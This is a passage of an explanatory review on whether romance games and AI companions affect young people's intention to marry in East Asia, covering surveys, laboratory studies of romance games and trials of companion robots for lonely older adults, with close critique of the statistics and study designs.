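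People who spent more time with their character scored higher on closeness, realness, enjoyment, immersion and competence. These feelings went with different views of marriage, and those who felt close to the character and found the bond real had less intention of marrying. Romantic anthropomorphism, which means seeing the character as a partner with genuine feelings, partly accounted for this link. People with a strong bond of this kind more often wished the character were real, and those who wished for that were less inclined to marry a human. Dolan suggests that they may have compared human partners with an ideal.

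By contrast, people who felt happy and capable with their character had a more positive view of marriage and felt more able to get married. This fits Yasushi Harada's view that a man can learn from harmless mistakes in a game, although a man who feels competent with a scripted girlfriend may not be competent with a real one.

The researchers were surprised to find that more immersed players held more strongly to traditional marriage norms. They had expected immersion to make players lose touch with social expectations. Dolan attributes the result to romance games often following familiar ideas of how courtship should go. People who already believe in those ideas may also become immersed more easily in stories about them.

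Several of these paths can affect the same person at once, so the total matters more than any single path. A mediation analysis calculates each path by multiplying two links. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an extra hour a day with the character goes with 0.5 points more closeness, and each point of closeness goes with 0.2 points less marriage intention. The path through closeness is then 0.5 × −0.2, or −0.10. If the same hour goes with 0.4 points more competence, and each point of competence goes with 0.3 points more intention, the second path is +0.12. The two nearly cancel out, so an accurate report of the first path alone could cause undue alarm. Dolan gives the direction of the real paths but not their sizes or sum, so we can't tell from his account whether heavy users were more or less keen to marry overall.

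Closeness, immersion and competence all had stronger links with men's answers than with women's. Competence went with a better view of marriage, so the stronger links in men don't simply mean that virtual girlfriends put men off marriage more than virtual boyfriends put women off. Dolan mentions evolved differences between the sexes and earlier research suggesting that men attach themselves more readily to non-human companions. A more mundane explanation is that men and women tend to play different games. If most of the women had played otome games and most of the men hadn't, the games could account for the difference.

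### Why the survey can't show what virtual partners do

Two women could give the same answers to the questionnaire for different reasons. One used to go on blind dates, but stopped after she took up a romance game and came to feel that her character understood her. The other decided at university that she would never marry, and took up the game years later because she still liked love stories. Both now feel close to a character and don't intend to marry. The game changed only the first woman's plans, but the analysis would treat both as cases in which playing led to closeness with a character and that closeness weakened the wish to marry.

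The second woman is an example of selection. The statistics can't rule out cases like hers, because the researcher chooses the direction of each effect and the software estimates only its strength. Dolan also mentions that people with little interest in marriage may be the ones who start virtual relationships.

If researchers had questioned both women before they started playing and again two years later, the second woman's case would no longer be misleading, because her first answers would already show her decision. The first woman could still have gone through something else in those two years, such as losing her job.

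A separate problem is that all 503 participants had a virtual partner, so Zhao and colleagues could only compare more involved users with less involved ones. If taking up a virtual partner lowered everyone's marriage intention by one point and further hours made no difference, a survey of users would find no link between hours and intention, and the games would look harmless. The opposite mistake is also possible, because the heaviest players might be the least keen to marry even if users as a group are as keen as classmates who have never played.

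Snowball sampling probably makes this worse, because keen players tend to refer other keen players. They are unlikely to refer a man who tried *VR Kanojo* for a week and got bored.

A later Chinese survey also lacks a comparison group. *From virtual attachments to real-world fertility desires* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 612 players of *Chinese Parents*, a game that simulates growing up and raising a family under Chinese social pressures. How deeply players concentrated on the game was linked to their wish for children only indirectly, through their feelings for the characters. The researchers note that caring for a virtual family might awaken the wish for a real one or partly satisfy it. They would need to know how much people who don't play want children to find out which.

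### Who wants to play a romance game

If selection explains much of this, people drawn to romance games should differ from others before they start playing. For *What factors attract people to play romantic video games?* (2020), Koike, Loughnan and colleagues recruited psychology students at Doshisha University in Kyoto without asking for players, showed them a short video of a game and asked how much they wanted to play it. The same group later ran experiments in which people did play.

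In the first study, 43 students watched two and a half minutes of *LovePlus*. The 25 women had to answer as if they were male players, which makes their answers hard to interpret. Loneliness, self-esteem and satisfaction with life were not reliably linked to the wish to play. The students rated the importance of a human-sounding voice in such a game at 5.6 out of 7, and touch at 4.2.

In the second study, the researchers showed 281 students an advertisement for a game, one game for the 175 men and another for the 106 women. This time lonelier students were slightly keener to play. The correlation was 0.13, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one, so loneliness could account for less than 2% (0.13 squared) of the differences in how keen students were. Students were also keener if they thought such games would build their confidence and social skills (0.28) or expected the game to make them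 feel good (0.37).

When Koike and colleagues tested five of these factors together, only the expected good feelings and the importance of a voice still predicted the wish to play. Loneliness and social skills no longer did. The researchers nevertheless present the wish to practise for real romance as one of the two key motives. They may be right, because students who expected the game to improve their skills usually also expected to enjoy it, and it is hard to separate the effects of two beliefs that go together in a test like this. But students rated the benefit to their skills at only 2.9 out of 7 on average.

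People who play to practise for a human partner presumably still want one. They would be the opposite of the players that critics of the games have in mind, and they might explain the link between competence and marriage in the Chinese survey.

These students are a poor guide to people who live with a virtual partner, though. Their average wish to play was 24 on a scale from 1 to 100, and nobody played a game. Loneliness had only a small role, which suggests that the idea of a romance game doesn't appeal only to lonely people, but the loneliest students might still be the ones who keep playing for years. Koike and colleagues also didn't ask whether the students meant to marry, so the kind of selection that would matter most for Zhao and colleagues remains untested.

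### How many young people still mean to marry

Japan has the longest record. Its National Institute of Population and Social Security Research surveys single people about every five years. In June 2021, the second year of the pandemic, it approached a random national sample of 14,011. GHDx, a catalogue of health data, lists 7,826 valid responses from people aged 18 to 54. The Japan Times (2022) reported that, among those under 35 who had never married, about 81% of men and 84% of women intended to marry some day. These were the lowest figures since 1982, down from 86% and 89% in 2015.

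Far fewer of them were seeing anyone. According to *Growing Indifference to Relationships and Sex in Japan*, 72% of the single men and 64% of the single women were not in a relationship with someone of the opposite sex, and one in three had no particular interest in having one. Some people evidently hope to marry eventually but don't want a boyfriend or girlfriend now.

A newer survey attracted more alarming headlines. On 31 August 2026, Japan's Children and Families Agency published interim results from an online survey of people aged 15 to 39, in which 35% of those who had never married said they had no intention of marrying. In 2021, 17% of men and 15% of women said so. The share appears to have doubled in five years, as language-model companions arrived.

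The two surveys don't support that comparison. Unseen Japan's *35% of Unmarried Young Japanese Don't Intend to Marry* explains that the 2021 survey asked about never marrying in one's lifetime, while the new one asked about having no intention to marry. The agency also used an online panel instead of a random sample, and included 15-year-olds. Women made up 62% of respondents, and the agency itself urged caution in quoting the overall figures. The Nippon Foundation's *Less Than 40% of Japanese Want to Have Children* reports an earlier poll of 3,935 single people, in which 33% didn't intend to marry and 21% didn't know. The wording and the sample could therefore explain much of the apparent jump.

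The 35% figure also drew attention away from the other answers. Japan Today's *35% of unmarried young people in Japan say they do not plan* reports that 37.5% wanted to marry some day, 10.3% within two or three years and 9.5% as soon as possible. Together these groups made up 57%, so more people wanted to marry than didn't.

When asked what stood in the way of marriage, 40.0% of the unmarried respondents chose worries about having enough income for a stable married life. Another 34.4% feared losing free time, 32.6% had nobody they wanted to marry, and 30.3% lacked housing or the money for it. Unseen Japan reports that among those who didn't intend to marry, 53% simply didn't want to, 27% mentioned free time, 25% had nobody in mind, and 23% worried about money. People who would like to marry thus seem to worry more about income than those who have decided against it.

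Answers also varied by age and sex. Among women in their late thirties, 41% said there was nobody they wanted to marry, compared with 29% of men that age. Teenagers worried more than older people about an unfair share of housework and childcare, and girls worried about it more than boys. The Japan Times (2022) reported similar reasons from an earlier government survey. In that survey, one in four never-married people in their thirties did not want to marry, and they mentioned freedom, housework and money.

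China and South Korea publish counts of actual marriages, which are a more objective measure than stated intentions. Registrations in China rose after the pandemic to nearly 7.7 million in 2023, then fell by a fifth to 6.1 million in 2024, the lowest on record, according to Fortune (2025). They rose by 10.8% to 6.765 million in 2025, according to Global Times' *China records 6.77 million marriage registrations* (2026), but fell again in 2026. Yicai Global's *New Marriages in China Sink to 18-Year Low in First Nine Months* reports 4.65 million marriages from January to September 2026, about 10% fewer than in the same months of 2025, with the fall growing steeper each quarter.

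The number of marriages in South Korea has risen over the past two years, with the highest July figure since 2015, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's July births hit 7-year high amid growing marriages* (2026). In September 2026 there were 11.7% fewer marriages than a year earlier, but Kim (2026), in *1~9월 출생아 14.3% 늘어 역대 최대…서울·경기 주도*, notes that the September 2025 figure was unusually high and that the autumn holiday, which fell in October in 2025, left fewer days for registering. Over the first nine months of 2026, 182,173 couples married, 3.4% more than in the same months of 2025. Third-quarter marriages fell by 0.8% because fewer people remarried, although first marriages rose.

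### Whether virtual partners explain the decline

Virtual partners could be part of the reason for fewer marriages in Japan and China even if few people marry a hologram or other character. Games and chatbots might make single life a little more comfortable for millions of people, so that fewer of them put up with the awkwardness of dating. According to Koike and colleagues, the games might be tempting because a character never turns the player down for good and never has a bad day, and a player who says the wrong thing can start again. They put the Japanese market for romance games at $130 million in 2014.

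Some answers in the Japanese surveys fit this. A third of single people have no particular interest in a partner, about half put leisure and hobbies ahead of marriage, and many can't find anyone they want to marry. Romance games are a hobby, and a perfect character might make the men or women at work seem disappointing. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen (2026) followed 16 young adults with AI partners through diaries and interviews. They said the relationship made them less interested in romance with people and raised their expectations of future partners, but also taught them social skills and gave them the confidence to wait for someone who would treat them well. Few people would call it harm if a woman turned down a bad husband for that reason, even though her decision would lower the marriage figures.

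The timing in China also seems to suggest a link between virtual romance and fewer marriages. *Love and Producer* came out in December 2017, and Geo News' *China's marriages drop to decade low, deepening demographic concerns* reports that marriage registrations in the first quarter of 2026 were about half their 2017 level.

That match is weaker than it looks, because the number of marriages hasn't fallen steadily as virtual partners spread. It dropped by a fifth in 2024, rose by a tenth in 2025 and dropped again in 2026. Virtual partners are unlikely to explain these swings, since players would have had to leave their characters for a year and then go back. Demographers quoted in *China's marriages rise for first time in years, but demographic decline persists* (Zhao Meng) attribute the 2025 rise to an auspicious lunar calendar, simpler registration and local rewards for marrying. Since May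 2025 couples have been able to register anywhere in the country, and *前三季度全国结婚登记464.8万对* (Lin, 2026) reports that about a million have used the new rule. Some of them may have married earlier than planned, which would have left fewer weddings for 2026. Virtual partners could still have a slow effect on marriage, but yearly totals can't separate it from these swings.

South Korea is a bigger problem for the claim because marriages there rose in the same years that language-model companions became available. They might have risen even faster without chatbots, and The Korea Times' *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record* (2026) mentions that more Koreans are now in their thirties, a common age to start a family. At the least, other influences can easily outweigh any effect of the chatbots.

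Japan has had romance games the longest, and its early years don't fit well with the claim that virtual romance displaces real relationships either. The share of single women with no sexual experience fell from the 1990s to the early 2000s, when the games were already on sale, and began to rise only in 2005. In 2015, six years after *LovePlus* came out, almost nine in ten young single people still intended to marry. Defenders of the claim can reply that the decisive change was the smartphone, which let people carry a virtual character with them. The drop in intentions to marry between 2015 and 2021 is consistent with that explanation, but equally consistent with an effect of anything else that spread in those years, including the pandemic.

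The number of users matters as much as the dates. Between 2015 and 2021, the share of young single Japanese men who intended to marry fell by about 4 percentage points, or 40 men in every 1,000. If 100 of those 1,000 men had taken up a virtual partner in that period, which is a guess, 40 of them would have had to give up on marriage because of it to explain the whole fall. If only 20 had taken one up, the fall would be only half explained even if all 20 had given up on marriage as a result.

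People deeply committed to virtual partners seem far too few to have lowered Japan's marriage rate. Gatebox's makers gave marriage certificates to 3,708 people, some of whom were joking, and a wedding planner described in Psychiatric Times (2026) holds at least one ceremony a month with a virtual character. About 514,000 couples married in Japan in 2021. There are many more casual users, and *LovePlus* alone sold more than 600,000 copies, but a man who played it for one summer is unlikely to have stayed single because of it. Virtual partners could have lowered the rate only if they strongly affected more devoted users than anyone has counted, or slightly affected a very large number of casual ones. The second is easier to believe but would be difficult to detect.

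The evidence for income, work and housing is more direct, because people mention them when asked. In China, Caixin's *推行全国通办，发放结婚奖励，结婚登记量为何仍下降？* (2026) attributes the long decline in marriages to a shrinking number of people of marrying age, later first marriages and young people's working and living conditions. The shrinking number of people of marrying age would reduce marriages even if nobody's wishes changed. Lin quotes a labour economist, Jiang Quanbao, who expects that helping young people find housing would make it easier for them to marry. *Online exposure to marriage information and marriage expectations of Generation Z* offers a rival explanation, which is what young people see about marriage on the same phones they use for romance games. Young Chinese who saw more online about the costs of marriage were less inclined to marry, and those who saw more about its benefits were more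 inclined. However, this is another mediation analysis, and people who have already lost interest in marriage may seek out posts that agree with them.

People's stated reasons aren't proof either. A man may say he earns too little because that sounds better than saying he is happy with a girl in a game, or because he has never connected the game with his not marrying. "I simply don't want to", the most common answer among those who didn't intend to marry, doesn't explain why they don't want to. News On Japan's *One in Three Unmarried Young People in Japan Plan to Stay Single* reports that many respondents in the 2026 survey also had trouble trusting other people or getting on with them. Such trouble might lead people both to avoid marriage and to enjoy a virtual partner, in which case the two would go together even if neither caused the other.

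Low income and virtual partners could also combine to keep people single. A man on short contracts may stop dating because he can't afford a family, then start a romance game because his evenings are empty. If he later finds a steady job, he might go back to dating, or he might by then be comfortable being single. In the second case, his income made him single and the game helped keep him single. Only a study that followed men like him for years could separate the effect of income from the effect of the game. But even one question about virtual partners in Japan's national survey would show how many people have one, and whether they are less keen to marry than other single people of the same age and income.

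## Laboratory studies of romance games

People who answer surveys about their virtual partners are already attached to them. Laboratory researchers can study people earlier, by introducing them to a character they have never met and questioning them immediately afterwards. Koike, Loughnan and Stanton (2023) did this three times for *Virtually in love*, which first appeared online in August 2022.

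### Half an hour with Clyde or Chris

In Study 1A, 61 women played *Castaway*, an English-language game from the Japanese company Voltage. The player is a journalist on a millionaire's cruise ship, and bad weather strands her on a tropical island with five attractive strangers. The researchers told every woman to choose Clyde, who flirts with her but goes no further. In Study 1B, 104 women played *Choices: Stories You Play*, from the American company Pixelberry. They pursued a character named Chris at a fictional university, in a story that includes sex. All the women were heterosexual and new to the game they played, and nearly four in ten had a human partner.

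Each woman rated her mood, downloaded the game onto her own phone, played the first two episodes for about 35 minutes and rated her mood again. The mood form listed eight pleasant words, such as "hopeful", and eight unpleasant ones, such as "lonely", each scored from 1 to 5. She then answered three sets of questions about Clyde or Chris, on scales from 1 to 7.

One set of statements measured romantic anthropomorphism, or how human the character seemed as a partner. The doctoral thesis behind these studies, *Virtually in Love* (Koike, 2020), lists all 18, including that Clyde is capable of thinking, telling right from wrong, feeling embarrassed and feeling hungry. The average score was close to 5, or "somewhat agree".

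A rating of 5 is hard to interpret. A woman who agrees that a character stranded on an island can feel hunger may be describing the story, as she might agree that Hamlet can feel rage, without necessarily believing that anything in her phone feels hunger. A chatbot often has much less story around it, so someone who said that it could feel pain might well mean the software.

Another set of questions measured how real the bond felt, for example whether Clyde cared for her in the game. The last set covered whether she would want him if he existed, with statements such as "If Clyde was a real person, I would ask him out".

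The table gives the main results, including those of Study 2, in which the women also met a real man.

| | Study 1A | Study 1B | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 61 | 104 | 78, all single |
| Game | *Castaway* | *Choices* | *Choices* |
| Statistical power | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Correlation: he seems human, bond feels real | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Correlation: he seems human, she would want him | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
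| Correlation: bond feels real, she would want him | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Correlation: bond feels real, change in positive mood | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Average change in positive mood | −0.26 | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| Average change in negative mood | −0.29 | −0.36 | −0.15 |

Women who saw the character as more human also found the bond more real, and those who found it more real were more interested in having him as a boyfriend. These links did not differ between women with and without a human partner. Seeing the character as human had almost no direct link with the change in mood (0.03 in Study 1A).

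Study 1A had a statistical power of 0.53, meaning it had a 53% chance of detecting the chain of links the researchers were looking for if it existed. Small studies that do find an effect tend to overestimate its size. This may be why the correlation between feeling that the bond was real and wanting the man was 0.73 in Study 1A but 0.60 in both later studies. The pattern itself appeared in all three studies, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

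The samples can't show whether culture matters. In Study 1A, 42 women identified as Asian and 19 as white, while in Study 1B, 21 identified as Asian and 83 as white. The two studies also used different games, and identifying as Asian or white doesn't indicate where a woman grew up.

Koike and colleagues think that seeing the character as human makes the bond feel real, which then makes the player want him and improves her mood. When they swapped the first two steps and ran the analysis again on all 243 women, they still found the link with wanting him but not the link with positive mood. They take this as support for their order, but the support is weak because each woman answered all these questions in one sitting, and mediation analysis has the same limits here as in the surveys. The questions also overlap. The scale for how real the bond felt includes the statements that Clyde made her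 happy and that he was an attractive man, so some link with mood and with wanting him was bound to appear.

In Study 1A, Koike and colleagues found no link between loneliness and how human Clyde seemed to the women, how real the bond felt or how much they wanted him. With only 61 women, the study could easily have missed a weak link, but its results give no sign that a first encounter with a character mainly affects lonely people.

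### How mood could fall while the bond seemed to help

In each of Koike and colleagues' three studies, the women's positive mood fell slightly on average, by 0.26 points on the five-point scale in Study 1A. Koike and colleagues write that a bond that felt real predicted an increase in positive mood, but this doesn't mean that the game cheered the women up on average.

Both can be true because a correlation compares the women with each other. Suppose two women arrive in the same mood. One finds Clyde wooden, and her positive mood drops by half a point. The other feels that he cares for her, and her mood doesn't change. Feeling cared for would then go with a better outcome, even though neither woman became happier. By a rough calculation from the published figures, positive mood in Study 1A would be expected to rise only for women who scored the bond above about 6.2 out of 7, and the average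 score was 4.65.

Negative mood also fell, so the women left both less enthusiastic and less tense. Perhaps they arrived a little excited and nervous about the experiment and calmed down while they sat with a phone. Women who read a magazine for the half hour might have changed in the same way, but the studies had no such group.

### Meeting a real man afterwards

For Study 2 the researchers recruited 87 single women and paid them £6 each. They excluded five who left questionnaires incomplete and four who already knew the man they were about to meet. The remaining 78 played *Choices* with Chris and answered the questions. Each woman then talked to one of two attractive men who were working with the researchers. He asked her to describe her ideal holiday, and they chatted on camera for about five minutes. Afterwards the women rated the man's looks at 6.6 out of 10 on average and their comfort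 in talking to him at 8.0.

Two raters who didn't know the study's purpose watched the recordings and scored how flirtatious, happy and relaxed each woman was. Their agreement was only fair to moderate. The three scores rose and fell together, so the researchers combined them into a single flirtatiousness score. This meant a woman could score well without flirting, for example by describing a beach cheerfully.

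None of the women's reactions to Chris reliably predicted that score, including how human he seemed, how real the bond felt, how much they wanted him and how their mood had changed.

This is mild evidence against one immediate harm, that half an hour of attention from Chris makes real men seem dull. If it did, the women who wanted Chris most should have been cooler towards the man in the room, and they weren't noticeably so. They weren't noticeably warmer either, as they might have been if the game had put them in the mood for romance. But each estimate had a margin of error of about 0.25, on a scale where 1 is a very strong link, as with a correlation, so a modest effect in either direction could have gone undetected.

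A bigger gap in the evidence is that all 78 women in *Virtually in love* had played the games. The paper reports that playing did not predict behaviour, but as in the survey of 503 Chinese users, the researchers compared only more and less involved players, so they couldn't have seen an effect that playing had on all of them. To test for such an effect, they would have had to send some women into the room who had not played.

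The meeting also left out most of courtship. The man was expecting her, kept the conversation going and couldn't turn her down. Displacement would be more likely to appear when a woman decides whether to accept an invitation to go out. Two episodes also give players too little practice to test Yasushi Harada's idea that they learn from harmless mistakes.

Koike's thesis gives a reason to expect harm later. People in a satisfying relationship tend to find other potential partners less desirable and pay them less attention, which helps the couple stay together. Someone satisfied with a virtual partner might start to treat potential human partners the same way. Few of the women can have been that satisfied with Chris by the end of the second episode, so Study 2 hardly tests this idea.

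Koike and colleagues also suggest that they found no effect because their characters were flat, cartoon-like and mostly still. More lifelike characters might influence behaviour more. They base this on research on violent games, where some studies find that realistic violence has a greater effect on aggression and others find no effect at all.

### Scripted characters and language models

The women could say only what a writer had prepared for them to say to Clyde or Chris. *Falling in love with AI virtual agents*, by Jin and colleagues, reports an experiment that more closely resembles using the new companions. Hedrih (2026), in *Brain scans shed light on why women develop romantic feelings for AI*, describes how the researchers divided 117 female students in central China into four groups. Each woman met a male character, either good-looking or not, who played a sympathetic former friend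 in scenes of mutual support and romantic confession. Two groups read his part as written text, and the other two had a conversation with him that was run by a language model.

When the male character was good-looking, women who could talk with him were much more romantically interested in him than women who only read, but talking made no difference when he was plain. So a better conversation didn't make up for a less attractive face, at least at a first meeting. People who fall for a text-only chatbot presumably do so for some other reason, perhaps because they imagine a face for it.

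In a second experiment, researchers recorded the brain activity of 42 students with boyfriends while the students recalled good-looking characters and their own boyfriends. Hedrih reports that the more interactive characters produced patterns very similar to those of real romantic love. Activity also fell in the supramarginal gyrus, a region that helps people tell their own emotions from someone else's. Jin and colleagues suspect that the women were projecting their own feelings onto a program that mirrored what they typed. Their guess is reasonable, but each brain region is involved in many functions, and remembering a conversation differs from remembering a page of text even without romance. The recordings therefore don't show that these women loved the character as they loved their boyfriends.

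Reading a page is also a poor substitute for playing a romance game, because players choose their replies. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *The Double-Edged Sword of Open-Ended Interaction*. They built a game about organising a campus festival and randomly assigned 130 young players to one of two versions. In one, players chose from prepared lines and the characters followed a script. In the other, players typed whatever they liked and a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, answered. One of the seven tasks was to win a character over. In the language-model version, the character had an affection score, like the hidden one in *Tokimeki Memorial*, that started at 20 and had to reach 100, but here the model decided after each message how many points to add or subtract.

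Social presence, the sense of being with somebody, averaged 5.48 with the language model and 5.40 with the script, a difference easily explained by chance. Players of the language-model version did not enjoy the game more overall. They felt freer, but found it more work to express themselves and trusted the characters less. The extra mental effort was especially large in the task of building a relationship. Even so, 16 of the 65 players who typed freely thought that task suited typing best, and half of those 16 said typing helped them connect emotionally. Players in both groups most often felt they were with a real person during an argument over the festival budget.

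Hsu and colleagues changed the typing and the replies together, so some of the extra effort probably came from having to write at all. Their game also wasn't a romance, and GPT-4.1-mini is well behind current models. Still, their result is hard to reconcile with the large difference that Jin and colleagues found. Both results could hold if being able to answer a character matters a good deal at first and who writes his replies matters less. In that case, the studies of scripted games are a better guide to a first evening with a chatbot than one would expect from the difference in technology.

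People's beliefs about who they are talking to also matter. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, a language model answered small-talk and more personal questions as if it were one of six invented students. On the personal questions, the model's answers created more closeness than real people's answers, but only when the model's answers were labeled as human-written. The model had produced all its answers beforehand, so text as fixed as a script could make readers feel close, though they felt less close when they knew an AI had written it.

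Young people in China also felt drawn to artificial characters they trusted less than a real person. In *Character style and relational judgments in human–AI romance*, Niu, She and colleagues (2026) showed 134 people aged 17 to 24 half-minute videos of four possible partners of the opposite sex. Three were artificial characters, in styles from flat anime to nearly human, and the fourth was a real student of ordinary looks. Participants trusted the real person more than any of the three characters. But women felt particularly close to the anime man, and men felt more passion for the nearly human woman. On commitment, which included willingness to marry, the real person scored reliably higher than two of the artificial characters but not the anime one. Participants did not talk with any of the partners, so these ratings reflect first impressions.

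### From half an hour to several years

Strong feelings for a character can start quickly. Akihiko Kondo remembers a single song that made him cry. An experiment might have recorded that moment, but not the ten years between the song and his wedding.

Feelings can also fade within days. Hikari, the student with the robot cushion, soon decided that it was only a machine, and many of the women who liked Clyde might have deleted him within the week. People in long relationships with characters are those who chose to continue, and they usually picked the character themselves. The 503 Chinese users whom Dolan describes answered similar questions about how real the bond felt, but they were already in a virtual romance, so their answers reflect a later stage than those of the women in the laboratory.

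Short experiments reveal even less about language-model companions than about scripted characters. A scripted character eventually runs out of story, but a chatbot that remembers its user has more to draw on in the sixth month than in the first half hour. The effort that Hsu and colleagues measured might shrink with practice, and users might tire of constant agreement or come to seek it out of habit. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey of games research, also says that lasting companions raise questions that short tests of dialogue can't answer.

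Koike had no time for a long study during the doctorate, but even a modest one would help. Researchers could randomly assign single women to play either a romance game or a different game, then ask both groups three months later how many dates they had been on. They would have to include the women who stopped playing after a week, because leaving them out would limit the results to women who liked the game enough to continue, much like a survey of fans.

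## Trials of companion robots with older people living alone

Researchers have tested companion robots for older people in randomised trials, which romance games still lack. The typical participant is a widow of about eighty who wants company or help with her daily routine, so the results apply less directly to virtual partners.

### Four weeks with BOCCO emo in Tokyo

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* (Murayama and Takase, 2025) reports a trial with people aged 65 or over who lived alone in or near Tokyo and scored at least 6 on a short loneliness test that runs from 3 to 12. The recruitment flyers invited them to chat with a robot and did not emphasize loneliness. A computer randomly assigned 36 of them to have a small robot called BOCCO emo at home for four weeks. The other 37 carried on as before and could have the robot afterwards. Five people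 dropped out, leaving 34 in each group. The average age of those remaining was 82, and 64 of the 68 were women.

BOCCO emo delivered messages and quizzes every morning and evening and reminded its user about pills, meals and appointments. Relatives could type a message on a phone for the robot to speak aloud. The user could also talk to the robot about her day whenever she liked, and she averaged between five and six exchanges a day.

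On the 20-item UCLA scale, loneliness fell by 3.7 points with the robot and by 0.6 without it, so the best estimate of the robot's benefit is 3.1 points. A woman would improve by about that much if she changed three of her answers by one step, from "always" to "sometimes". The 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, ran from 0.4 to 5.9 points. The robot therefore probably helped, but the benefit could be very small.

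Murayama and Takase planned the trial around a difference of 7 points because an earlier trial of Paro, a robot seal, had found one that large. Even the upper end of their interval was below 7 points. Psychological well-being also improved by 1.9 points more than in the other group, on a scale of 0 to 25. Depression, self-rated health and how often people laughed did not change reliably.

The researchers also counted contact with other people, which few studies of robots do. Both groups met or phoned friends and relatives about 37 times a month, before and after the trial. The estimated effect of the robot was 0.1 more contacts a month, with an interval from 7.6 fewer to 7.8 more. The researchers therefore found no sign that the robot displaced human contact, but they could have missed a loss of nearly two contacts a week. They also found no sign that feeling less lonely led people to go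 out more.

### The people who wrote the robot's replies

In these conversations, BOCCO emo sent a recording of what the user said to a trained operator, who wrote a sympathetic reply for the robot to read out. The operators worked in shifts around the clock, so users could get a reply at any hour, though not always from the same person.

The trial therefore tested a staffed message service as much as a robot. Murayama and Takase report that participants found the replies authentic because they came from people, so participants evidently knew about the operators. A 90-year-old woman said that talking to a robot can feel mechanical, but this was more like talking with a person, which reassured her.

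Murayama and Takase expect the result to hold for automatic robots too, because people who use them describe similar experiences. But people can describe two products similarly and still benefit from them to different degrees. In the laboratory research on closeness, people felt less close to a conversation partner when they knew an AI had written the answers. An older woman might likewise value a language model's replies less than an operator's, even if they were equally kind, because nobody had listened to her.

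Of the 42 points that the researchers picked out of participants' comments, 17 were about reassurance or company, and 20 were about quizzes, reminders and a steadier routine. A robot could provide everything mentioned in those 20 without an operator. To find out how much the operators mattered, researchers would need two more groups, one with a robot that ran on a language model and one that received the operators' messages by telephone. If the telephone group improved as much as the original robot group, the robot's body added nothing.

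The people who had waited later received robots too, and Murayama and Takase (2026) combined data from both groups' weeks with a robot in *Participant Characteristics Associated With Loneliness Reduction During a Digital Social Robot Intervention*. Among 67 people, loneliness fell by an average of 2.6 points, but individual changes ranged from a fall of 18 to a rise of 13. People who had little contact with others beforehand improved more. The fall was about 2 points larger for people with one to three contacts a week than for those with at least four, and about 2 points larger again for those with less than one. If this holds up, a welfare office with too few robots should give them to the most isolated people first. But the analysis had no group without a robot, and isolated people might have improved more even without one.

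The two groups' results are also hard to reconcile. If the first group's loneliness fell by 3.7 points, the second group's must have fallen by only about 1.5 to produce an average of 2.6. Yet after adjusting for participants' other characteristics, Murayama and Takase report that the first group improved by about 3 points less than the second. They find this difficult to explain and suggest that the different periods contributed.

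### How much credit a doll deserves

The South Korean single-arm study followed 278 people with a Hyodol doll, four times as many as the Tokyo trial. *Socially Assistive Robot Hyodol for Depressive Symptoms of Community-Dwelling Older Adults* reports that loneliness fell by 2.7 points and that the number of people at high risk of depression, defined as a score of 10 or more out of 15, fell from 92 to 51. The average depression score fell by only 1.6 points, so some of the people who left the high-risk group may have gone from 10 to 9 and felt much the same.

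The 2.7-point fall in loneliness includes the effects of everything else that happened to these people in six months. The comparison group in the Tokyo trial, which had no robot, improved by 0.6 points. Subtracting that as a rough estimate of how much scores drift leaves 2.1 points. But that group got no extra help, whereas all the Hyodol users received home-care visits, and researchers interviewed them by video about their mood and offered counselling. The visits and interviews could easily have lowered loneliness by a point. If they did, and the change from winter to summer lowered it by another half a point, the doll's effect would be 0.6 points. If the visits and interviews accounted for all 2.1 points, the doll had no effect.

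The 2.7-point fall in loneliness could also understate the effect of the doll and the visits. Some of these people probably grew frailer or lost a friend during the six months. If the group's loneliness would otherwise have risen by a point, the doll and the visits together made a difference of 3.7 points. All these allowances are invented, and the study contains no data for estimating real ones. A second group with the same visits and interviews but no doll would have shown how much difference the doll made.

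One finding does seem to involve the doll itself. The people who most often started a free chat with it improved by 4.7 points on the depression test, compared with 2.2 for those in the middle and 1.0 for those who chatted least. How often people stroked the doll or played its songs and quizzes had no such link to improvement. If the chats caused the improvement, that would be encouraging for language-model companions, which are better at free chat than at Hyodol's other functions. But people whose mood is improving for other reasons may also feel more like talking, and the most and least talkative groups had only about twenty members each.

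Among the 14 participants whom interviewers diagnosed with significant depressive symptoms, neither loneliness nor depression changed significantly, and the average score on one of the two depression tests got slightly worse. Fourteen people are too few to prove that the doll can't help, but Jung and colleagues conclude that people with more serious depression may need medication or other care as well. They also mention earlier research in which Hyodol users' depression improved less during the pandemic than before it. The doll was the same, so the circumstances around it must have affected the result.

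Hyodol's maker has since studied about 1,230 older people living alone. According to The Korea Herald's *Can AI robots replace family?* (2026), the group at high risk of depression shrank by 35.7% and the group at high risk of loneliness by 24.7%. This was another before-and-after comparison, and its larger sample doesn't make up for the lack of a control group.

### Bigger effects in weaker studies

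Some other East Asian studies report much larger gains, but these tend to have the weakest designs. In Seoul, 31 older people living alone took part in twelve group sessions with PIO, a parrot-shaped robot. They hatched it from an egg, fed it, made it clothes, taught it to speak and did gymnastics with it. After six weeks, their loneliness scores had fallen by 11.3 points, compared with 0.5 in a group of 33 who had no sessions. The effect was more than three times as large as the one in Tokyo.

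But people who wanted the PIO programme got it, and the researcher then looked for similar people to compare them with. Those who wanted to raise a robot parrot may also have been ready for other changes. Seven of the 31 people in the programme had been to college, compared with one of the 33 in the comparison group. Satake, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety*, point out this difference and left the depression result out of one of their summaries because of inconsistent reporting. The average depression score at the start was above 20 in both groups, on a test whose usual maximum is 15. Pandemic rules stopped participants from chatting during the sessions, so conversation between them probably doesn't explain the gain, but leaving home twice a week and getting attention from staff might.

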